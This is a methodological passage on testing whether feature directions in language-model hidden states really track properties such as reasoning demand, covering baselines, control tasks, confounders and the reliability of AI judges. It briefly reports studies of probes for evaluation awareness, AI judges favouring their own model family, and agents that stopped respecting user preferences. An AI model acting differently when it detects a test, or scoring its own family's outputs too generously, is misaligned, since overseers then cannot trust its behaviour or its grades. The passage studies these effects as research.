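Some datasets may be too small to split into three sets. Cross-validation divides the questions into, for example, five parts and tests each part with a direction built on the other four. Researchers then have to choose the layer using only those four parts. Each part also gets a slightly different direction, so projections from different parts may not be on the same scale. Miglani and colleagues avoid this by comparing only attempts at the same problem, which always fall in the same part. To correlate projections with judge scores, researchers could compute ρ within each part and average the five values.

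### What the two baselines rule out

Shuffling the scores (step 5) breaks any link between a question and its score but leaves everything else in place. If *k* of *m* shuffled runs have a test ρ at least as high as the real run's, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). A low *p*-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the real result, including luck in building the direction and choosing the layer. With a proper test set, the test ρ values from the shuffled runs should average about zero. If they are clearly positive, information is leaking from the test questions into the direction.

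The same method would measure the inflation in a study that has no test set. Hong and colleagues could shuffle GPT-4o's scores, rebuild the direction from the same questions and compute ρ again. The average ρ over repeated shuffles would show how much correlation comes from reusing the scores, and they wouldn't need to estimate *D*.

Comparing against random directions (step 6) tests whether almost any direction would correlate with the scores. Suppose one axis has 90% of the variance in the hidden states, the rest is spread over thousands of dimensions, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with that axis and not with any other. A typical random direction would then have an absolute correlation of about 0.5 with the scores. A feature direction with a correlation of 0.55 would be nothing special, even though it would easily exceed the correlations with shuffled scores in a large sample.

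Comparing against random directions or shuffled scores doesn't solve the problem of the reused rubric. A direction that tracked only digits would beat random directions, and it would also beat shuffled scores, because shuffling breaks the link between digits and scores too.

### Control tasks

A plain shuffle can be too easy to beat when items share a structure that predicts their labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem when probing hidden states from written reasoning. Transplanted states led to correct answers more often when they came from earlier positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

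They controlled for this with two sets of artificial labels. In one, all states at the same position shared a random label, so a probe could succeed only by identifying a state's position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes had found something beyond position, because they beat this second control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

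*Refit the Probe* (2026) also keeps each label at its original position when it shuffles. Its models track a changing state through a sequence, such as the current order of three objects, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. For the three objects, which have six possible orders, control probes were about 17.7% accurate. Guessing evenly among the six would give 16.7%, so position alone gives a small advantage, which is included in the control's accuracy.

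Both papers follow Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which examines whether a successful probe reads a property from the hidden states or learns the task itself. One of its control tasks replaces each distinct word's part of speech with a random tag, so "dog" might be tag 7 in every sentence. Because each word keeps its tag, a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

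Selectivity depends on how researchers set up the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) starts from a two-layer probe that had low selectivity at its default settings. It proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which it says doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection by questioning the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. Hidden states usually contain the identity of the word, so a method that reads this identity well can attach any tag to it. The paper probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. This method was 74.48% accurate on random word tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective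 method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A difference in means has little capacity to memorise because it uses only two averages. A control task would still be useful for the reasoning direction, with random labels assigned to subject fields instead of words. Researchers could randomly label seven of MMLU-Pro's 14 fields "reasoning" and the other seven "memory", build a direction from these labels and test it on new questions from the same fields. Suppose such directions typically had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.95 for the real groups. Knowing a question's field would then be enough to achieve most of the real direction's gain over the chance level of 0.5, so the 0.95 would be weaker evidence of a reasoning feature than a comparison with chance suggests. The control directions could reach 0.85 without memorising anything, because the hidden states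 do contain the field.

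## Length, vocabulary and subject as rival explanations

If a question's field is enough to guess its group, the field may be a confounder, a third property that influences both the projection and the judge's score. Length and vocabulary may also be confounders. Suppose that questions requiring reasoning tend to be longer than recall questions, and that a direction represents only length. Longer questions then have higher projections and also get higher scores, because more of them require reasoning. The projections and scores agree, even though the direction holds no information about reasoning beyond what length provides.

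When length is the only link between projection and score, their correlation is roughly the product of two others:

ρ(projection, score) ≈ ρ(projection, length) × ρ(score, length)

If length is the only link between projection and score, and it correlates at 0.9 with each, then projection and score correlate at about 0.81. For length alone to produce LLaMA's 0.84, it would have to correlate at about 0.92 with both. Hong and colleagues report neither of length's correlations. In MMLU-Pro, length could even lower the correlation between projection and score, because legal problems often include a long story and tend to score low on the rubric.

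Held-out questions from the same benchmarks don't remove a confounder, because if reasoning questions are longer in the set used to build a direction, they will also be longer in the test set. Changing the dataset is a harder test, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with their direction for whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. They compared it with a classifier that used only text embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes from the question's text. On held-out questions from the same trivia dataset, the text embeddings did slightly better than the direction. On questions about birth years, the direction's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than that of the best alternative. The trivia results alone would have given no reason to think that the hidden states held anything useful beyond the text of the question.

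### Nabi's controls for length and vocabulary

Nabi first compared MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with the single-fact questions in PopQA. Prompt length in tokens alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994, so a direction that separated them equally well could have represented only length.

Pairing each maths problem with a PopQA question of nearly the same length left only 20 questions. Nabi therefore added GSM8K and another trivia collection, TriviaQA, and matched the two groups less strictly, using length bins ten tokens wide. This produced the set of 400 questions on which the reasoning direction reached an AUROC of 1.00. The same set allows a comparison with simpler classifiers:

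| Classifier | AUROC | Mistakes in 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.66 | 141 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.991 | 16 |
| Difference in means, best layer | 1.000 | 1 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.48 | 205 |

TF-IDF represents a question by how often each word occurs in it, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection and ignoring word order. Matching the questions' lengths removed most of the information that length carried about their group, but their words still identified the group almost every time.

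Nabi infers from the remaining gap that hidden states contain more information for separating the groups than word statistics do. The gap in AUROC is weak evidence for this because it is only about 0.009, smaller than the standard deviation of TF-IDF's AUROC across the five test folds (0.011). The difference in mistakes, 16 for TF-IDF and one for hidden states, is more convincing, even though the hidden-state result comes from the best of 28 layers.

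A classifier can beat TF-IDF and still rely on vocabulary. TF-IDF learned its word weights from about 320 questions at a time, so it could not use words that appeared only in the test questions. "Hexagon" appears near "triangle" many times in a language model's training text, so the model's hidden states can represent both as mathematical words. A direction for mathematical subject matter could therefore beat TF-IDF without representing reasoning. Text embeddings would be a fairer baseline because they also encode which words are related.

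Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell one explanation from another. A perfect detector of mathematical topics and a perfect detector of reasoning would both have an AUROC of 1.000 on these 400 questions. At the first layer, where hidden states are still close to the input words, the difference in means already reached about 0.992, almost the same as TF-IDF, so later layers could add at most about 0.008.

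The perfect score also weakens Nabi's argument that the model does not spread the distinction over several features, such as length, topic and format. Nabi's evidence is that a probe using all 1,024 dimensions did no better than a single direction, but the single direction had already scored 1.000, so no probe could have done better. A single direction can also combine several features, because the difference in means includes every feature whose average differs between the groups. If reasoning questions are longer, more mathematical and more numerical, *r* points partly along all three.

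Nabi appropriately claims only that the direction separates these task groups, not that it is a reasoning mechanism, and lists the strong TF-IDF result as a limitation. The study is a single-author preprint on one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it uses group labels instead of judge scores. Still, the reasoning-direction study's two groups also include GSM8K and PopQA, so the same checks on length and vocabulary would be worth running there.

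### Partial rank correlation

Matching discards questions. Partial rank correlation keeps them all and estimates how well projection and score agree among questions of equal length:

1. Rank the questions by projection, by score and by length.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the projection ranks from the length ranks, and keep the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted ranks).
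3. Do the same for the score ranks.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

A formula gives the same result directly from three ordinary values of ρ. With *P* for projection, *S* for score and *L* for length,

ρ(*PS*, given *L*) = (ρ*PS* − ρ*PL* × ρ*SL*) / √((1 − ρ*PL*²)(1 − ρ*SL*²))

Suppose projection and score correlate at 0.75, and length correlates at 0.7 with the projection and 0.8 with the score. The partial correlation between projection and score, controlling for length, is then (0.75 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.44. Length could account for much of the original correlation, but not all of it.

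The correction works only as well as researchers can measure the confounder. Counting tokens is easy, but measuring how mathematical a question sounds is not. Suppose this quality is the only reason projection and score correlate at 0.75, and it correlates equally with both. Controlling for a perfect measure of it would give a partial correlation of zero. Controlling for a measure that correlates at 0.8 with the real quality would give about 0.52, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that most of the agreement had another cause.

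### A correction that reversed the sign

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows how much correcting for the length of a model's written solution can change a result. As a model writes, its hidden state at a given layer traces a path from token to token. The paper measures the path's directness, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the total distance travelled.

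Longer paths are less direct even if nothing else changes. For a random walk in many dimensions, directness is about 1/√*n* after *n* equal steps, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Models write more on harder problems, so length alone makes their paths on those problems look less direct.

The paper fits a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the solution's length, then correlates the residuals with the problem's difficulty. For six reasoning models on competitive-programming problems, the median ρ between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after. Harder problems tended to have less direct paths, but those paths tended to be more direct than the solution's length would predict.

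| Problems | Median corrected ρ, reasoning models | Median corrected ρ, matched models without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The paper adjusts only directness for length, not difficulty, so these figures are not quite partial correlations. They also depend on the assumed relation between length and directness. The paper repeated the analysis with three other corrections and compared the results with those from the main one. A correction based on 1/√length agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.96). One that used the logarithms of both quantities gave unrelated results (−0.003), and comparing solutions within length bins gave largely opposite ones (−0.62). In programming, the gap between the two kinds of model remained under all four corrections, but its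 size varied.

A study of projections and judge scores would also have to choose a correction. Reporting ρ before correction and after two or three different corrections would show readers how much ρ depends on that choice.

### When a control removes the property itself

Hard questions may be long because they have more reasoning steps. If so, controlling for length also removes part of the reasoning demand that the direction is supposed to represent.

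Suppose the number of steps in a question influences its projection, score and length, and correlates at 0.87 with each. Suppose also that length affects neither the projection nor the score. Any two of the three measures then correlate at 0.75, and the partial correlation between projection and score, controlling for length, is (0.75 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.43. This is close to the 0.44 in the earlier example, even though reasoning demand now accounts for the whole 0.75 correlation between projection and score. We therefore cannot tell from the three correlations alone whether length is a confounder or a consequence of reasoning demand.

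*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of controlling for too much. The researchers used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the likeliest explanation) respectively. A probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then removed everything that a linear regression could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

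The result does not support such a strong conclusion. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so grouping the examples by source or by type of reasoning gives the same groups. Removing what the source predicts essentially subtracts each group's average hidden state, which would bring a linear probe down to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. No statistical correction can separate the effect of source from that of reasoning type in this design. Taking each type of reasoning from several benchmarks would help.

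Sahoo and colleagues have better evidence from comparing the model's written answers with descriptions of the three types. Only 42.5% of the answers were closest to the intended type, which is somewhat above chance but suggests that the model did not reason very differently on the three benchmarks.

### Correlation within each subject

Researchers can control for subject by computing ρ separately in each field. The invented example below has four questions in each of three fields, listed in order of projection.

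| Field | Projections | Judge scores | ρ within the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2 | 0 |
| Biology | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 |
| Physics | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | 0.85, 0.95, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 |

As with the equal groups earlier, ordering the three fields correctly is enough to produce a high ρ, here 0.90 over all twelve questions. A direction that represented only the field could produce this pattern.

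Computing the correlation within each field would need no new data, because MMLU-Pro already labels its questions by field. If the reported correlations cover about 600 questions, the 14 fields average about 43 questions each. The uncertainty would then be about ±0.3 for a single field's ρ, but only about ±0.08 for the average over all the fields. Restriction of range should make that average somewhat lower than the pooled value. An average near zero would damage the claim much more than a drop from 0.84 to 0.5.

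Surface features also explain less when the problems all come from one source. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* tried to predict difficulty from five simple features of the prompt (character count, word count, share of distinct tokens, number of numerals and number of sentences). These accounted for only about 4% of the variation in difficulty among its programming problems and 8% among its maths problems. Difficulty is not the same as reasoning demand, but the contrast with Nabi's 0.994 suggests that it is much easier to tell two benchmarks apart by surface features than to rank the problems within one.

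### Matched and rewritten questions

Matching on vocabulary is harder than matching on length. Nabi suggests matching questions on their TF-IDF scores, which would lose more data. But these scores separate recall questions from reasoning questions with an AUROC of 0.991, so few recall questions score like reasoning questions, and those few may be atypical. Researchers can instead write new recall questions whose vocabulary is closer to that of reasoning questions.

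Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness. Probes for it are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova first matched the lengths of the two sets, because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user request 113. Devbunova then had a second model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational test items. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

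| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and user requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format rather than a formal tone. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

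The second probe's success is harder to interpret because all its examples of ordinary use came from one collection of user conversations and its evaluation examples came from other datasets. The probe could have learned to recognise that collection's typical subject matter, which the rewriting preserved. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only proxies.

Rewriting can also introduce new differences. In some of the prompts, the rewriting model had filled in answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94–95% afterwards. Without the clean-up, the effect of format would have looked considerably smaller.

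Heidari and colleagues also used matching to build their direction. The two prompts in each of their 16 pairs have the same style, length and topic, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of what the prompts share. The researchers think the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the evaluation prompts can mention a test or benchmark explicitly, so the direction could still partly represent such words.

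A good rewrite for reasoning demand changes the number of steps and almost nothing else. The original can be the pencil question from earlier: "A box holds 12 pencils. Maria buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pencils. How many does she have left?"

| Property changed | Rewrite | Expected projection if the direction represents reasoning demand |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | End with "How many does she give away?" | Lower |
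| Length | Add "The shop is on a busy street, and it is raining when she arrives." | About the same |
| Subject | "A treaty has 12 articles. A state signs 3 such treaties and withdraws from 7 articles. How many still bind it?" | About the same |

The first rewrite keeps the original's numbers and exact word count but states the answer. TF-IDF would barely distinguish the two versions. If the projection hardly changes between them, the direction probably represents something other than reasoning demand, such as numbers or mathematical topics.

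The length rewrite addresses the problem that partial correlation could not solve by making the question longer without adding a step. If the projection still rises, length itself affects it. If the projection stays the same across many such rewrites, the correlation with length in the original questions probably came from the extra steps in longer questions, and controlling for length would be a mistake.

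Researchers would need a few hundred originals from different fields, because a single pair could differ by chance. Dividing the average change in projection by the gap between the reasoning and recall groups makes the results comparable. If padding raised the projection by 40% of the gap while removing the steps lowered it by only 5%, "length direction" would be a better name for the direction.

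### One direction across formats, subjects and languages

Hong and colleagues argue that their direction reflects more than superficial wording because it works across formats, subjects and languages. This is a good argument against some confounders.

Answer format cannot explain the separation, because both groups contain multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Language cannot explain it either, because the word problems in ten languages fall on the same side as the English ones, and the Chinese humanities questions fall on the other side with English recall questions. This pattern also rules out an explanation based on particular English words.

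The evidence against subject as the explanation is also fairly strong. Hong and colleagues plotted MMLU-Pro questions by field for LLaMA and Gemma and found that questions requiring reasoning fell in the same region regardless of field. A direction that represented only the field would have placed all the history questions together, whatever their scores. But plots of separate groups do not show how well the projection orders questions within a field, which a within-field ρ would measure.

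Numbers and calculation may still explain the result, because they tend to raise scores under the rubric. Even a high-scoring history question probably contains numbers, and digits look much the same in many languages. Testing across formats, fields and languages therefore does little to separate reasoning from arithmetic.

Length also remains a possible explanation for at least some comparisons. A word problem is usually longer than a PopQA question in any language, and the study doesn't report how projection varies with length. A difference in means combines all the features that differ on average, so the same direction could separate GSM8K from PopQA mainly by length and the two halves of MMLU-Pro mainly by numbers.

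One could test several of these explanations together by computing ρ within each field, using only questions without numbers and a rubric that does not reward calculation.

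## Errors in the judge's scores

Even with a fair rubric and well-matched questions, the judge would still make mistakes. Suppose a question should score 0.6 for reasoning demand. If the judge gives it 0.5 on one run and 0.7 on the next, the error is random. Random error makes the correlation between projections and scores too low, but it shrinks when researchers average many gradings. If the judge gives 0.8 every time because the question contains an equation, the error is systematic. More gradings won't reduce it, and it can make the correlation far too high.

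### How random error hides a correlation

Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, showed in 1904 how random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of projection × reliability of judge score)

A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items. If two gradings of the same questions correlate at 0.81, the judge's reliability is 0.81. The projection's reliability is about 1 because it has almost no random error: a model run twice on the same text produces nearly the same hidden state. A true correlation of 0.80 between the projection and the judged trait would then be measured as 0.80 × √0.81 = 0.72.

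Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability reverses the effect of the judge's errors. If GPT-4o's gradings had a reliability of 0.81, LLaMA's correlation of 0.84 would become 0.93. This correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to everything else. A reliability of 0.70 would put the corrected correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible and would suggest that the assumption is wrong. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

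*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary between runs. Twelve judges each graded responses to 5,000 prompts ten times, with the usual random sampling of output tokens. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%.

Reliability can't be calculated from these percentages alone, because it also depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Reliability is then 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.5²) = 0.90 if the responses' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but 0.50 if those averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores bunched near the top of the scale, where even a little noise can change the order of responses.

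Averaging repeated gradings is a simple way to make the scores more reliable. If one grading has reliability *r*, the average of *k* gradings has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.50, averaging four gradings gives 0.80 and averaging ten gives 0.91. Turning off random sampling is not a substitute, because the judge then repeats nearly the same score every time and its reliability looks almost perfect however wrong the score is.

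### How a shared cue creates a correlation

Let *P* be the property and *C* an unrelated cue, such as how technical a question sounds. Both have a variance of 1 and they are independent. Suppose that

judge score = 0.6*P* + 0.8*C*
projection = *C*

The projection and the judge score correlate at 0.8, although the projection contains no information about the property. A reliability check would not reveal the problem, because repeated gradings would agree perfectly. Correcting for attenuation would not help either, since it can only raise the correlation.

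*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) contains a possible example of judge error in ratings of trust. The study tested AI agents that start useful work without being asked, and two language models rated how much a simulated user would trust each agent. The trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the agents' scores for doing the work well, and the judges seemed to penalize agents little for doing more or less on their own than the user wanted. But when 30 people read logs of similar interactions, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent stopped respecting the user's preferences, even though its work was correct.

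The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Technical competence is one of the five components of trust that the judges rated, so trust and task scores should correlate somewhat. Language models also helped to grade the tasks, so a good general impression of an agent could have raised both scores, much as classmates' opinions of a child did in Campbell and Fiske's data. The participants also read scenarios written for them, not the runs the judges graded.

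### How far the property can be from the judge's score

If researchers know the correlation *a* between the projection and the judge's scores, and the correlation *b* between the judge's scores and the true property, they can work out the range of possible correlations between the projection and the property.

1. Rescale all three measures to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call them *X* (projection), *J* (judge score) and *T* (true property).
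2. Split the projection into a part that the judge score predicts and a remainder: *X* = *aJ* + √(1 − *a*²)*U*, where *U* has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with *J*.
3. Split the property in the same way: *T* = *bJ* + √(1 − *b*²)*V*.
4. Multiply the two expressions and take the average. The terms that combine *J* with *U* or *V* vanish, which leaves

corr(*X*, *T*) = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × corr(*U*, *V*)

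The correlation between the remainders can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between projection and property lies within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

In the example with the cue, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, which gives a range of 0 to 0.96. The true value is 0, the bottom of that range. The bound also holds for Spearman's ρ if all three correlations use ranks of the same items.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which language models grade medical text, and gives a sense of realistic values of *b*. In 13 studies that reported a correlation between the judge's scores and experts' ratings, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Grading medical text differs from grading reasoning demand, and ten of the 13 correlations are ordinary ones, so applying them to the reasoning-direction study is only an illustration.

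| Judge's correlation with the property | LLaMA (*a* = 0.840) | Mistral (*a* = 0.752) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (lowest) | −0.16 to 0.83 | −0.30 to 0.90 |
| 0.69 (median) | 0.19 to 0.97 | 0.04 to 1.00 |
| 0.94 (highest) | 0.60 to 0.97 | 0.48 to 0.93 |

With a typical judge, LLaMA's 0.84 is therefore compatible with anything from a weak to an almost perfect relation. The whole range is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1, which for LLaMA requires *b* to be above 0.54.

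The same numbers also provide a test for shared cues. If the projection and the judge have only the property in common, *a* equals *b* times the correlation between projection and property, so *a* cannot exceed *b*. With *a* = 0.84 and *b* = 0.69, that correlation would have to be 1.22, which is impossible, so the projection and the judge must share something else. Random error in the human ratings lowers *b*, so this conclusion requires correcting for that error first.

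### Checks against human raters

To estimate *b*, researchers compare the judge's scores with human ratings, and the choice of items makes a great difference.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy and had Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct grade the analogies from 1 to 5. Fifteen people used the judge's rubric to rate 90 responses, three for each of 30 topics. Each topic had one response to a plain request, one to a plain request with steering, and one to a request for an analogy. The raters did not know which was which. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's scores at ρ = 0.663 (95% interval 0.534 to 0.763).

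Disagreement among the raters explains little of why the correlation is below 1. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.637. If this is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of 15 raters has a reliability of about 0.96, which would lower the correlation by only 2%.

The test is also easier because the raters gave the three versions very different scores. A judge could reach a correlation of 0.663 mainly by telling the versions apart, as with the equal groups earlier. Measuring the correlation within each version would be a stricter test.

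Xu's results also show that a judge can rank models correctly but get the size of a difference between them wrong. The table compares the raters' and the judge's average scores for the same three models.

| Response | Raters' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Plain request with steering | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Request for an analogy | 3.80 | 4.07 |

The raters and the judge put the versions in the same order, but steering raised the raters' average score by 1.84 points and the judge's by only 0.61. The judge's averages cover all 300 test topics and the raters' only 30, though the choice of topics is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap matters a lot for claims about how much a property changes, but a rank correlation cannot detect it.

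Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used an easier test in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied directions for traits such as evil and humour, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly a text shows a trait. Two people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. They agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and 173 of 190 pairs, about 91% in each case.

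A rather inaccurate judge could agree with people on 91% of pairs if each pair combines a text from the bottom fifth of the judge's scores with one from the top fifth. If human and judge scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of about 0.6 would be enough. On randomly chosen pairs, the same judge would agree with people only about 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

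No human comparison covered the middle of the judge's scale. This matters because Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept texts that scored above 50 when they built their directions, including texts between 50 and 70, which fall within the untested range. One of their examples of early steering towards humour, with a score of 39.6, does too. They caution that fine differences between stages of training may depend on the judge.

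### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Researchers often check a judge by repeating the grading with another. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new direction for each of their four traits had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one. This is good evidence that the directions do not depend on one judge's quirks, but weaker evidence that either judge is accurate. The judges only filtered texts that the model had written under opposite prompts. Those prompts already separated the groups, so a much worse filter might have produced similar directions.

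In the example with the cue, two judges that both computed 0.6*P* + 0.8*C* would agree perfectly, yet their scores would correlate with the property at only 0.6. Judges trained on similar text can easily rely on the same cues.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it limits how accurate both can be, while even high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. By the bound above, if two judges' scores correlate at *r*, they cannot both correlate with the property above √((1 + *r*)/2). This limit is 0.87 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.77 when *r* is 0.2.

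### Bunched scores, wording and model families

Judges often use only a few points on a scale. Girrbach and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses, where a good judge should score the better response higher. The judges scored each response separately, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. GPT-4's preferences determined which response counted as better, so the results also reflect how well the judges agree with GPT-4.

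| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tied | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A judge that uses more of the scale does not necessarily make finer distinctions. The longer scale reduced ties for both judges. For Llama, matches with GPT-4 increased by 11 percentage points and reversals by only 4. For InternLM, both increased by about 17 or 18 points, so it ordered the newly untied pairs no better than chance.

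Researchers with access to the judge's output probabilities can compute an average score instead of using the score the judge writes. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.4 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the average is 7.6. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 7.4, although 7 is the most likely score in both cases. Averaging removes sampling noise but not systematic error. Girrbach and colleagues tested this method and a related one, which uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked if a response is good. In pairwise comparisons, both methods matched written scores or improved on them by up to 5 percentage points.

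Asking the judge to compare two texts directly can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used comparisons to detect small shifts in how much climate answers emphasise values such as social justice, because separate scores were too coarse (R² below 0.03). To correlate the judge's comparisons with projections, researchers could score each question by the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing all pairs of 600 questions would take 179,700 comparisons, but comparing each question with 20 random others would take only about 6,000. Judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the judge should see each pair in both orders.

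Small changes in instructions can also shift scores. Li and colleagues describe a medical-education judge that marked leniently until instructed to be stricter. In the evaluation-awareness study, a new scale and new instructions changed what the scores mostly measured. Grading a few hundred items under several wordings of the same rubric would show how much the items' ranking depends on the wording.

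Judges may also favour their own model family. *Play Favorites* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs, and those of related models, higher than their quality justified. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues suggest but don't measure, is that a judge overlooks errors that its whole family tends to make.

If the judge gives every response from one model the same bonus, the order of that model's responses doesn't change, so the bonus can distort ρ only when it is computed across models. If the judge overlooks errors, it raises the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones, which can also change the order within a single model.

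Xu's judge belonged to the same family as some of the models it graded. Its scores correlated more strongly with human judgments for responses from Qwen (ρ = 0.807) than for those from Gemma (0.604) or Llama (0.502). The judge could still have favored Qwen, because adding the same amount to every Qwen response's score would not change these correlations. Xu attributes Llama's low correlation to the weak effect of steering on that model, which left smaller differences between responses to rank.

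In the reasoning-direction study, GPT-4o graded exam questions rather than model outputs, so bias toward its own writing is much less of a concern.

### When a probe beats the judge

Low agreement between a projection and a judge may come from errors in the judge's scores. *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compares probes on hidden states with language-model judges and reward models, which are trained to score responses by human preference. Over 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety, the probes picked the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge.

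If the probe and the judge make independent mistakes at these rates, they agree on 0.781 × 0.701 + 0.219 × 0.299 = 61% of pairs. When they disagree, the probe is correct on about 60% of those pairs. A perfect probe would agree with the judge on 70% of pairs, while a probe that made exactly the same mistakes as the judge would agree on 100%. Choosing the layer or direction that agrees best with the judge can therefore produce a less accurate probe.

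The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because probes learn from labelled examples, whereas the GPT-5.4 judge had only instructions. Optimising the judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. The probes also came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes largely from wide margins in some settings. On creative writing graded by experts, for example, probes were right 96% of the time and reward models only 11–15%, so the reward models usually scored the worse text higher.

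So a probe with good human labels can be a better measure than a judge, but not every feature direction is better than every judge. A direction built from the judge's own scores has no source of accuracy independent of the judge. Human labels also have limits. *JudgeBreak* found that every method was close to chance where annotators disagreed, with accuracy of at most 57% in two such datasets.

### Several judges and a human-graded sample

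Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors they do not share. Suppose each judge's score is 0.6 times the property plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Errors | One judge | Four judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Half of the error variance shared | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Identical | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Judges from different model families, given differently worded rubrics, are more likely to make independent errors than four runs of one model. In the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, panels of judges were among those that agreed best with experts, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96. However, the panels were tested on different tasks from the other judges, so their material may have been easier.

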